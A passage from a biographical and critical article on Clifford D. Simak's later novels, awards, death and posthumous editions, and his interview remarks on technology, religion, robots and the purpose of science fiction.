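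But the Encyclopedia allows a good many exceptions. Simak published fifteen novels from 1970 on, and it speaks well of four:

- *A Choice of Gods* (1972). Nearly all of humanity has vanished overnight, and the few who remain live for thousands of years. The Encyclopedia finds it more honestly moving than his other treatments of the same themes.
- *A Heritage of Stars* (1977), a quest through a world that has lost its technology. It won the Jupiter Award, a prize from college teachers of science fiction.
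- *The Fellowship of the Talisman* (1978), a fantasy that the editor Lester del Rey had asked him for.
- *The Visitors* (1980), in which huge black boxes land, eat trees and begin giving people presents. The Encyclopedia thinks it may be the best of the late novels, because Simak allowed himself some irony.

It also sees strengths in *Project Pope* (1981), but thinks that Simak's reluctance to understand computers weakened it.

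Simak agreed about *A Choice of Gods*. He told Gunn in 1971 that he hoped people would like it, and named it among his favourites in 1976. In his 1978 interview with Muriel Becker, he said it had no hero, no villain and no action, but "it did have something to say". His agent was appalled by it, but the publisher paid him his biggest advance for it. He didn't share the critics' dislike of the whimsy, though. In the same interview he spoke fondly of *The Goblin Reservation* and said that *Out of Their Minds* (1970), in which creatures of the human imagination hunt a newsman, probably had the best critical potential of anything he had written. Few critics seem to have pursued that suggestion.

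### Lifetime honours

Simak received most of his career honours in these years. In 1971 he was guest of honour at the Boston Worldcon, when writers and fans were quarrelling over the New Wave. Science Fiction and Other Suspect Ruminations' *Exploration Log 6* (2024) contrasts Isaac Asimov's hostility to the movement with Simak's speech, which welcomed all sides to a "forum of ideas". He entered the First Fandom Hall of Fame in 1973, according to Fancyclopedia. First Fandom is an association of people who were active in science fiction before 1938, and its honour is evidently what the Los Angeles Times obituary calls the "Science Fiction Hall of Fame".

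The Grand Master award was the most important of these honours because it came from other writers. SFWA had given it only to Heinlein and Williamson before Simak, and did not choose Asimov until 1986, according to SFWA's own dates. Since 2002 the award has been named after Damon Knight, the critic who had called Simak's *Cosmic Engineers* a pot-boiler.

Sources date Simak's Grand Master award to either 1976 or 1977, and both dates are defensible, because SFWA almost certainly chose him in 1976 and presented the award in 1977. SFWA says that it conferred the award in 1976, but its page doesn't give the year of his ceremony. For Williamson, it says that it conferred the award in 1975 and held the ceremony in 1976. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *SFWA Grand Master Award* goes by the year of presentation, and lists Heinlein under 1975, Williamson under 1976 and Simak under 1977. SFWA's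 list contains an error (it dates the fourth Grand Master, L. Sprague de Camp, to 2015, fifteen years after his death), but its dates for the first three are all one year earlier than the encyclopedia's.

The Los Angeles Times obituary credits Simak with three Nebulas, "including the Grand Master". SFWA's record lists one Nebula, for a short story in 1981. The Grand Master award is a separate honour, and counting it as a Nebula would bring the total only to two.

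The Horror Writers Association named Simak, Fritz Leiber and Frank Belknap Long the first three winners of its Bram Stoker Award for Lifetime Achievement. The association lists the award under 1987. Science Fiction Awards Database's *Bram Stoker Awards 1988* lists it under 1988 but gives 1987 as the year of eligibility, so both dates refer to the same award. Simak was a strange choice for a horror prize, though he did write a few frightening stories, among them "Good Night, Mr. James", which the television series *The Outer Limits* adapted in 1964. He called the story vicious and joked that this was why it was the only one of his to reach television.

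### "Grotto of the Dancing Deer"

According to the Encyclopedia, Simak's short stories held up better than his novels in his last years, and the awards for "Grotto of the Dancing Deer" (April 1980) support that view. In the story, an archaeologist named Boyd returns to a painted cave in the Pyrenees after the dig has ended. Behind the known paintings he finds a hidden grotto where comical animals dance and play, unlike anything in serious cave art. He works out that the painter was Luis, a local labourer on his own dig, who plays a bone pipe and has been alive since the Ice Age. Luis has survived by never standing out and has no great wisdom to pass on, but he is lonely and wanted one person to know his secret.

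Enoch Wallace in *Way Station* and Luis in "Grotto of the Dancing Deer" are both ageless men who must keep quiet about it, but Luis has no alien visitors to talk to. "Grotto of the Dancing Deer" won the Nebula and the Hugo in 1981, as well as the Locus Award and the readers' poll of *Analog*, where it had appeared. Simak was 77 at the Denver Worldcon that September, twenty-two years after his first Hugo.

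### Last novel, death and later editions

Simak went on writing into his eighties with a friend's help. In his last novel, *Highway of Eternity* (1986), a family of refugees from the far future hides in the past from superior beings who want to turn everyone into pure thought. Simak sympathizes with the refugees, although in *City*, forty years earlier, he had most people go gladly to Jupiter to become something better than human.

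He died at Riverside Medical Center in Minneapolis on 25 April 1988, aged 83.

Two Retro Hugos followed. A Retro Hugo is named for the year when it would have been given, not the year of the ceremony. The Hugo Awards' *1939 Retro Hugo Awards Announced* (2014) reports that "Rule 18", his 1938 football story, won at a ceremony in London on 14 August 2014. A reader asked under the announcement whether the story existed anywhere except in the original magazine and one scarce collection, so some voters may have gone by Simak's name. "City", a much better-known story, won a 1945 Retro Hugo, and The Hugo Awards' *1945 Retro-Hugo Awards Announced* (2020) dates the online ceremony to 30 July 2020.

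His short fiction took a long time to come back into print in full. Francis Lyall edited a series of British selections published from 1986 to 1997. Darkside Press started a collected edition in 2004 but gave up after two volumes. Open Road Media then published *The Complete Short Fiction of Clifford D. Simak*, prepared by David Wixon, which includes the Westerns and war stories among the science fiction. The first volume, from 2015, contains a story Simak wrote in 1973 for *The Last Dangerous Visions*, an anthology its editor, Harlan Ellison, never finished. The set had twelve volumes in 2017, the number some accounts give, but two more came out in 2023, and the last of them includes "Rule 18".

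## What did he say in public about technology, robots and science fiction?

Simak's own statements about technology were usually milder than his interviewers expected. His characters often give up their machines, and interviewers tended to assume that he wanted everybody to do the same. Nearly all his recorded remarks on technology come from the late interviews that Joachim Boaz, who has a doctorate in history, summarised on his site, Science Fiction and Other Suspect Ruminations.

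### Technology and war

Paul Walker, who interviewed Simak over the first half of 1972, suggested that in Simak's stories technology was not worth the anxiety, greed and nuclear terror that came with it. Simak disagreed. "There is nothing wrong with technology," he said. He thought it ought to make life better and more meaningful, and he blamed people for using it instead "to advance the cause of our commercial-industrial society".

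He sounded less friendly to technology in his 1980 interview with *Lan's Lantern*. They were discussing "Shotgun Cure" (1961), a story in which an alien offers a cure for every illness, but with a drawback. Boaz quotes Simak as saying that "technology itself was a disease", perhaps the greatest of all. He then corrected himself, saying it was not necessarily technology but the rat race and "this high-pressured society we live in", which could be "tied directly to technology".

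Some of the difference comes from the context. In 1972 he was resisting someone else's reading of his work, and in 1980 he was explaining one of his own plots. The remark about disease may therefore describe the story more than his opinion. The correction is a better guide to what he thought, but it goes further than what he told Walker. If technology itself produces the pressure, putting it to better uses might not be enough.

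In May 1973, between these two interviews, he described two possible futures to Jim Young of the fanzine *Rune*. In one, humanity remains "a great technological race" and reaches the stars despite the speed of light. In the other, people take technology so far that its triumphs stop meaning anything to them, and they give it up. Simak thought the counterculture might not last, but that people might look back on it as a forerunner, because its members talked about "meaningful existence" rather than worldly success. He expected people to try to simplify their lives over the next hundred years, and possibly to use less energy. The oil embargo that made saving energy a national concern began five months later.

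People reach the second future only by going through technology and losing interest in it, so it is not a return to the farm. This fits what he told Walker about intelligence. He regarded it as a tool for eventually understanding the universe and as the forerunner of something else that would achieve the purpose of life. In 1980 he was still talking about something "greater than intelligence" that might matter to people in the far future. He also believed in extrasensory perception, and told Young that scientists might lack the instruments to measure it. That belief probably made it easier for him to imagine people managing without machines.

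Simak said most about weapons to Darrell Schweitzer, whose *Interview with Clifford D. Simak* appeared in *Amazing Stories* in February 1980. They probably spoke in about 1978, because Simak refers to North Korea shooting down an American helicopter "last summer", which happened in July 1977. Schweitzer asked whether moral progress goes along with technological progress. Simak said that in the human case it does not, because we are too new to the technological age and "too entranced with our toys of destruction". But he hoped for total disarmament within about two hundred years. He thought it might come through psychological and sociological research, more reasonable leaders, and ordinary people putting pressure on their governments.

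Schweitzer objected that everyone would have to disarm at once, since a single armed country could dominate the rest. Simak didn't really answer this, saying only that two hundred years is a long time. Some of his evidence for moral progress was also poor. He said that no two religions were then at each other's throats, an odd claim for a newspaperman during the Lebanese civil war and the Troubles in Northern Ireland. He also said that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was honoured thirty years after his disgrace. The interval was actually nine years, from 1954 to 1963, which would have supported his case better.

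He was more hopeful about aliens. He argued that any species able to cross interstellar space would have learned to control its population and manufacture its raw materials, and would have machines that worked better than slaves. It would therefore have no reason to conquer anybody. He was arguing that enough technology removes the motives for war, so he probably didn't think technology was a disease.

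These remarks mostly form one position. Simak thought machines were useful, that people had misused them for profit and for war, and that people might one day outgrow them. He wavered on whether technology itself causes the hurried life he disliked. In 1972 he said it didn't, but in 1980 he suggested it did. The earlier answer fits better with the rest of what he said.

### Religion

Walker had taken Simak for an agnostic. Simak replied that he had never suggested he was one, and that he considered himself religious because he couldn't believe the universe had come about by pure chance. He did not accept God as a kindly old gentleman with a beard, but he said he would also rather not accept a "cold First Principle" interested only in keeping the universe orderly. He felt that whatever was there was "concerned, perhaps compassionate".

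*A Choice of Gods* came out in the same year. In the novel, the power at the centre of the galaxy is a remote intelligence called the Principle, which shows no affection for anyone. The Principle resembles the God that Simak told Walker he would rather not believe in, so it would be a mistake to read the novel as a statement of his own beliefs.

By 1980 Simak was more critical of religion than in his earlier interviews, as Boaz notes. He told *Lan's Lantern* he had a theory that "we might become a better race" if people clung less closely to their faith, and said he knew of towns where people wouldn't use a shop if the owner belonged to another congregation. But this example is about neighbours shunning each other, and he could object to that without contradicting anything he had told Walker.

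### Robots as "surrogate humans"

In the *Lan's Lantern* interview, Simak said he treated the robots in his stories as "surrogate humans". They have a person's loyalties and worries, and the reader judges how others treat them much as if they were people. Simak also thought people would make real robots very much in their own likeness, even if robots had no souls, and would build them as tools, even if they gave them names.

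The obvious problem with this is that a tool with a name and a person's feelings is a servant who can't quit. Simak doesn't seem to have discussed the problem in the interview, but he did in his fiction.

In "All the Traps of Earth" (1960), a robot named Richard Daniel has served one family for six hundred years. When its last member dies, the law requires the authorities to erase his memory, which is long overdue because the family had protected him. The law treats him as equipment and the erasure as maintenance, but to Richard Daniel, and to the reader, it is close to death. He escapes by clinging to the outside of a starship, and the journey gives him the power to see what is wrong with things and fix it. He wants to use his freedom to look after people, and he settles among human colonists who need his help.

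In *A Choice of Gods*, most of the human race has vanished, leaving the robots with hardly anyone to serve. Some keep house for the few people who remain. Others maintain a Christian monastery, since the humans no longer bother with religion, and another group is building an enormous machine that the humans don't understand. The people who vanished are living on other planets and have kept their technology, while those left on Earth have let it go and learned to travel to the stars with their minds. The novel thus contained both futures that Simak described to Young a year later.

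In *Project Pope* (1981), robots set up their own Vatican on a remote planet after human churches refuse to admit them. They spend centuries building a computer to be an infallible pope, and feed it knowledge that human psychics bring back from other times and places. When one psychic reports that she has found Heaven, the robots quarrel over whether their project should serve faith or knowledge.

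He told Schweitzer that neither he nor any other science-fiction writer could create a true alien, because "we can only think in human terms". He had tried for years. He thought Terry Carr had come closest, in "The Dance of the Changer and the Three" (1968), and that everyone else's aliens were human ideas twisted into strange shapes. If he was right, a writer inventing a robot's mind has the same problem, and making the robot a surrogate human is a sensible solution, though Simak was not discussing robots at that point.

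In "Skirmish" (1950), by contrast, the machines have no fondness for human beings and no wish to look after them. Joe Crane, a newspaper reporter, finds a metal thing like a rat in his office, and then his typewriter begins typing messages to him. Machines from another world have come to free the machines of Earth, and a sewing machine has already been seen rolling down the street by itself. By the end Crane is alone in his house, getting ready to fight. Earth's machines object to being used as tools, which is also Richard Daniel's situation, but they rise only after the outsiders stir them up.

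Simak does not seem to have predicted or warned of a machine revolt outside his fiction. In his 1953 speech, he mentioned robot stories only as a field that one writer opened and others developed. Revolt doesn't come up in the *Amazing* interview or in Boaz's summaries of the other interviews. The dangers Simak named were nuclear war and a society run for commerce.

### What science fiction was for

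Simak's earliest known statement about science fiction is "The Future of Science Fiction", which appeared in February 1941 in *Fantasite*, the fanzine of the Minneapolis Fantasy Society, and has been transcribed by Science Fiction and Other Suspect Ruminations. He was mainly interested in whether the stories were getting better. He thought they were, because "wooden men" no longer stalked through "wooden plots" and heroes seldom crossed Mars without oxygen. He hesitated to call the stories literature, and he did not suggest that they should predict anything or warn anybody.

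The article also supports two opinions about Campbell that he gave much later, so he evidently did not invent them in old age. It dates the great improvement to stories by Stanley Weinbaum, Jack Williamson and others from about 1934, three years before Campbell became an editor. It says that a hero can now be a farmer, a football player or an old soldier, which is almost exactly the list he gave Muriel Becker in 1978.

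In his 1953 library talk he claimed much more, saying that prediction was "the business of science fiction". He divided the field into prophecy stories, which work out the effects of an invention or a trend; essays in fictional form, usually on an ethical question; and adventure stories, which he was glad to see declining. He estimated that about half of all science fiction now dealt with the structure of society. He expected writers to keep noticing new dangers before the public did, and he thought their stories would serve a purpose beyond entertainment if they helped people recognise those dangers even slightly.

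His main example was "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about an atomic bomb, which *Astounding* printed in March 1944. Federal agents questioned Cartmill and Campbell to find out who had leaked the secret, but nobody had. Simak thought this showed how "deadly accurate" science fiction could be. But even by his own account, the bomb in the story would not have worked, and Campbell had given Cartmill much of the physics, which came from published research. Simak was more accurate about rockets. He said that a three-stage rocket could already hit the Moon, and a Soviet probe did so six years later.

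Simak may have adapted his case to his audience of librarians. They had to decide whether these books deserved shelf space, and would have been more persuaded to hear that science fiction was useful than that it was fun. But he also told them that enjoyment was its "stock in trade" and that any other purpose was subsidiary.

Simak defended the New Wave in his 1971 Worldcon speech, and Boaz's account of the speech mentions no predictions. Simak told the convention that the movement was becoming a very important part of science fiction, though he admitted that he didn't understand all the new stories. He said there had always been awful science fiction, some of it his own, and he bet that competent critics would find more good work in the last few years than in any earlier period. To readers who complained that the sense of wonder had gone, he replied that it "was never in the stories, but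 only in ourselves". Asimov applauded the speech, although he had written in *Galaxy* in 1967 that he hoped the New Wave would recede and uncover the "solid shore" of science fiction again.

Simak had some reservations about the New Wave, which he expressed more openly two years later. He told Young that a story should still have a story in it, and that "I'd hate to see us lose that". Young then asked whether science fiction should warn people about future problems. Simak thought it had done so successfully with stories about life after a nuclear war, but otherwise he did not think writers had achieved much as "pamphleteers rather than writers".

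That is a clear retreat from his position in 1953, though he had never put warnings ahead of entertainment. His opinion of the atomic stories, however, had improved. In 1953 he had told the librarians that the atomic-bomb story was exhausted and that a writer would have trouble selling one. Walter Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959), about monks preserving knowledge after a nuclear war, may have helped change his mind, since he told Young it was one of the finest science-fiction books ever written.

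He also changed his mind about whether science fiction was a kind of fantasy. In 1953 he mentioned that the Wisconsin writer August Derleth thought it was, but said that most people in the field, himself included, thought it had "earned the right to stand on its own". By 1972 he was inclined to call all imaginative stories fantasy. In 1976 he told *Janus* that "sf" was "a bastard term at best", and he told Schweitzer that the right name was "scientific fantasy".

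The most likely reason is that he had been mixing science fiction and fantasy himself, in *The Goblin Reservation* and several later novels. He told Schweitzer that he "took my lumps" for doing it. When Schweitzer brought up the rule that a writer shouldn't contradict known facts, such as the absence of dragons, Simak asked, "who in the hell makes these rules?" He wasn't perfectly consistent, though. In 1978 he welcomed the rise of fantasy but hoped it would not overtake science fiction, which only makes sense if the two are different.

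### Was he a political writer?

Boaz thinks words like "pastoral" encourage readers to mistake Simak's attacks on American business for nostalgia. In an article for the fanzine Journey Planet (2024), he argued that Simak's stories of the 1940s and 1950s draw on the farm and labour radicalism of the Midwest, particularly that of the Farmer-Labor Party of Minnesota, a third party that tried to unite farmers with city workers.

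Some of his evidence is in the stories themselves, such as the ruined farmers in "City". In *Short Story Reviews* (2024), Boaz describes "Full Cycle" (1955) as a reworking of "City" in which people leave the cities mainly because they fear nuclear war. In his *Book Review* (2024) of the collection *Worlds Without End*, Boaz adds that "Full Cycle" and the title story are both about what trade unions might become after the state breaks down. In "Worlds Without End" (1956), loyalty to one's union has replaced patriotism.

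This is good evidence that Simak was interested in organised labour and could imagine it replacing governments, but weaker evidence that he approved. The unions in "Worlds Without End" are dictatorships that allow "no wavering in the loyalty of any members", which suggests he wasn't an uncritical supporter.

The influences proposed for Simak are mostly inferred. On the page that introduces his article, Boaz says he "suggested" that the Farmer-Labor Party had influenced Simak. Boaz would also "wager" that Simak had read the sociologist C. Wright Mills, or at least a newspaper review of Mills's work on unions. One reader also suggested the Nonpartisan League, a farmers' movement that gave North Dakota a state-owned bank and flour mill, because Simak had worked on a newspaper in that state.

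All of this is possible, and a Midwestern newspaperman could hardly have avoided knowing about these movements. But the Farmer-Labor Party lost the 1938 election for governor of Minnesota shortly before Simak joined the Minneapolis papers, and it merged with the Democrats in April 1944, a month before "City" appeared. Simak doesn't mention the party, the League or Mills in the *Amazing* interview or in any of Boaz's summaries. The best support from outside the fiction is his complaint to Walker about "commercial-industrial society", which he made in 1972, well after the stories.

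The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction takes almost the opposite view, describing him as a man of "strong moral convictions and little real concern for ideas". That is too harsh if it includes ideas about society. *Ring Around the Sun* has a whole plan for wrecking the industrial economy, and for much of his career Simak returned to the question of what people would do without cities, employers or governments. The judgement is fairer if it means that he seldom worked his ideas out. His plan for disarmament was mostly to wait, and he never explained how people could keep their machines but get rid of the commercial society that used them badly.
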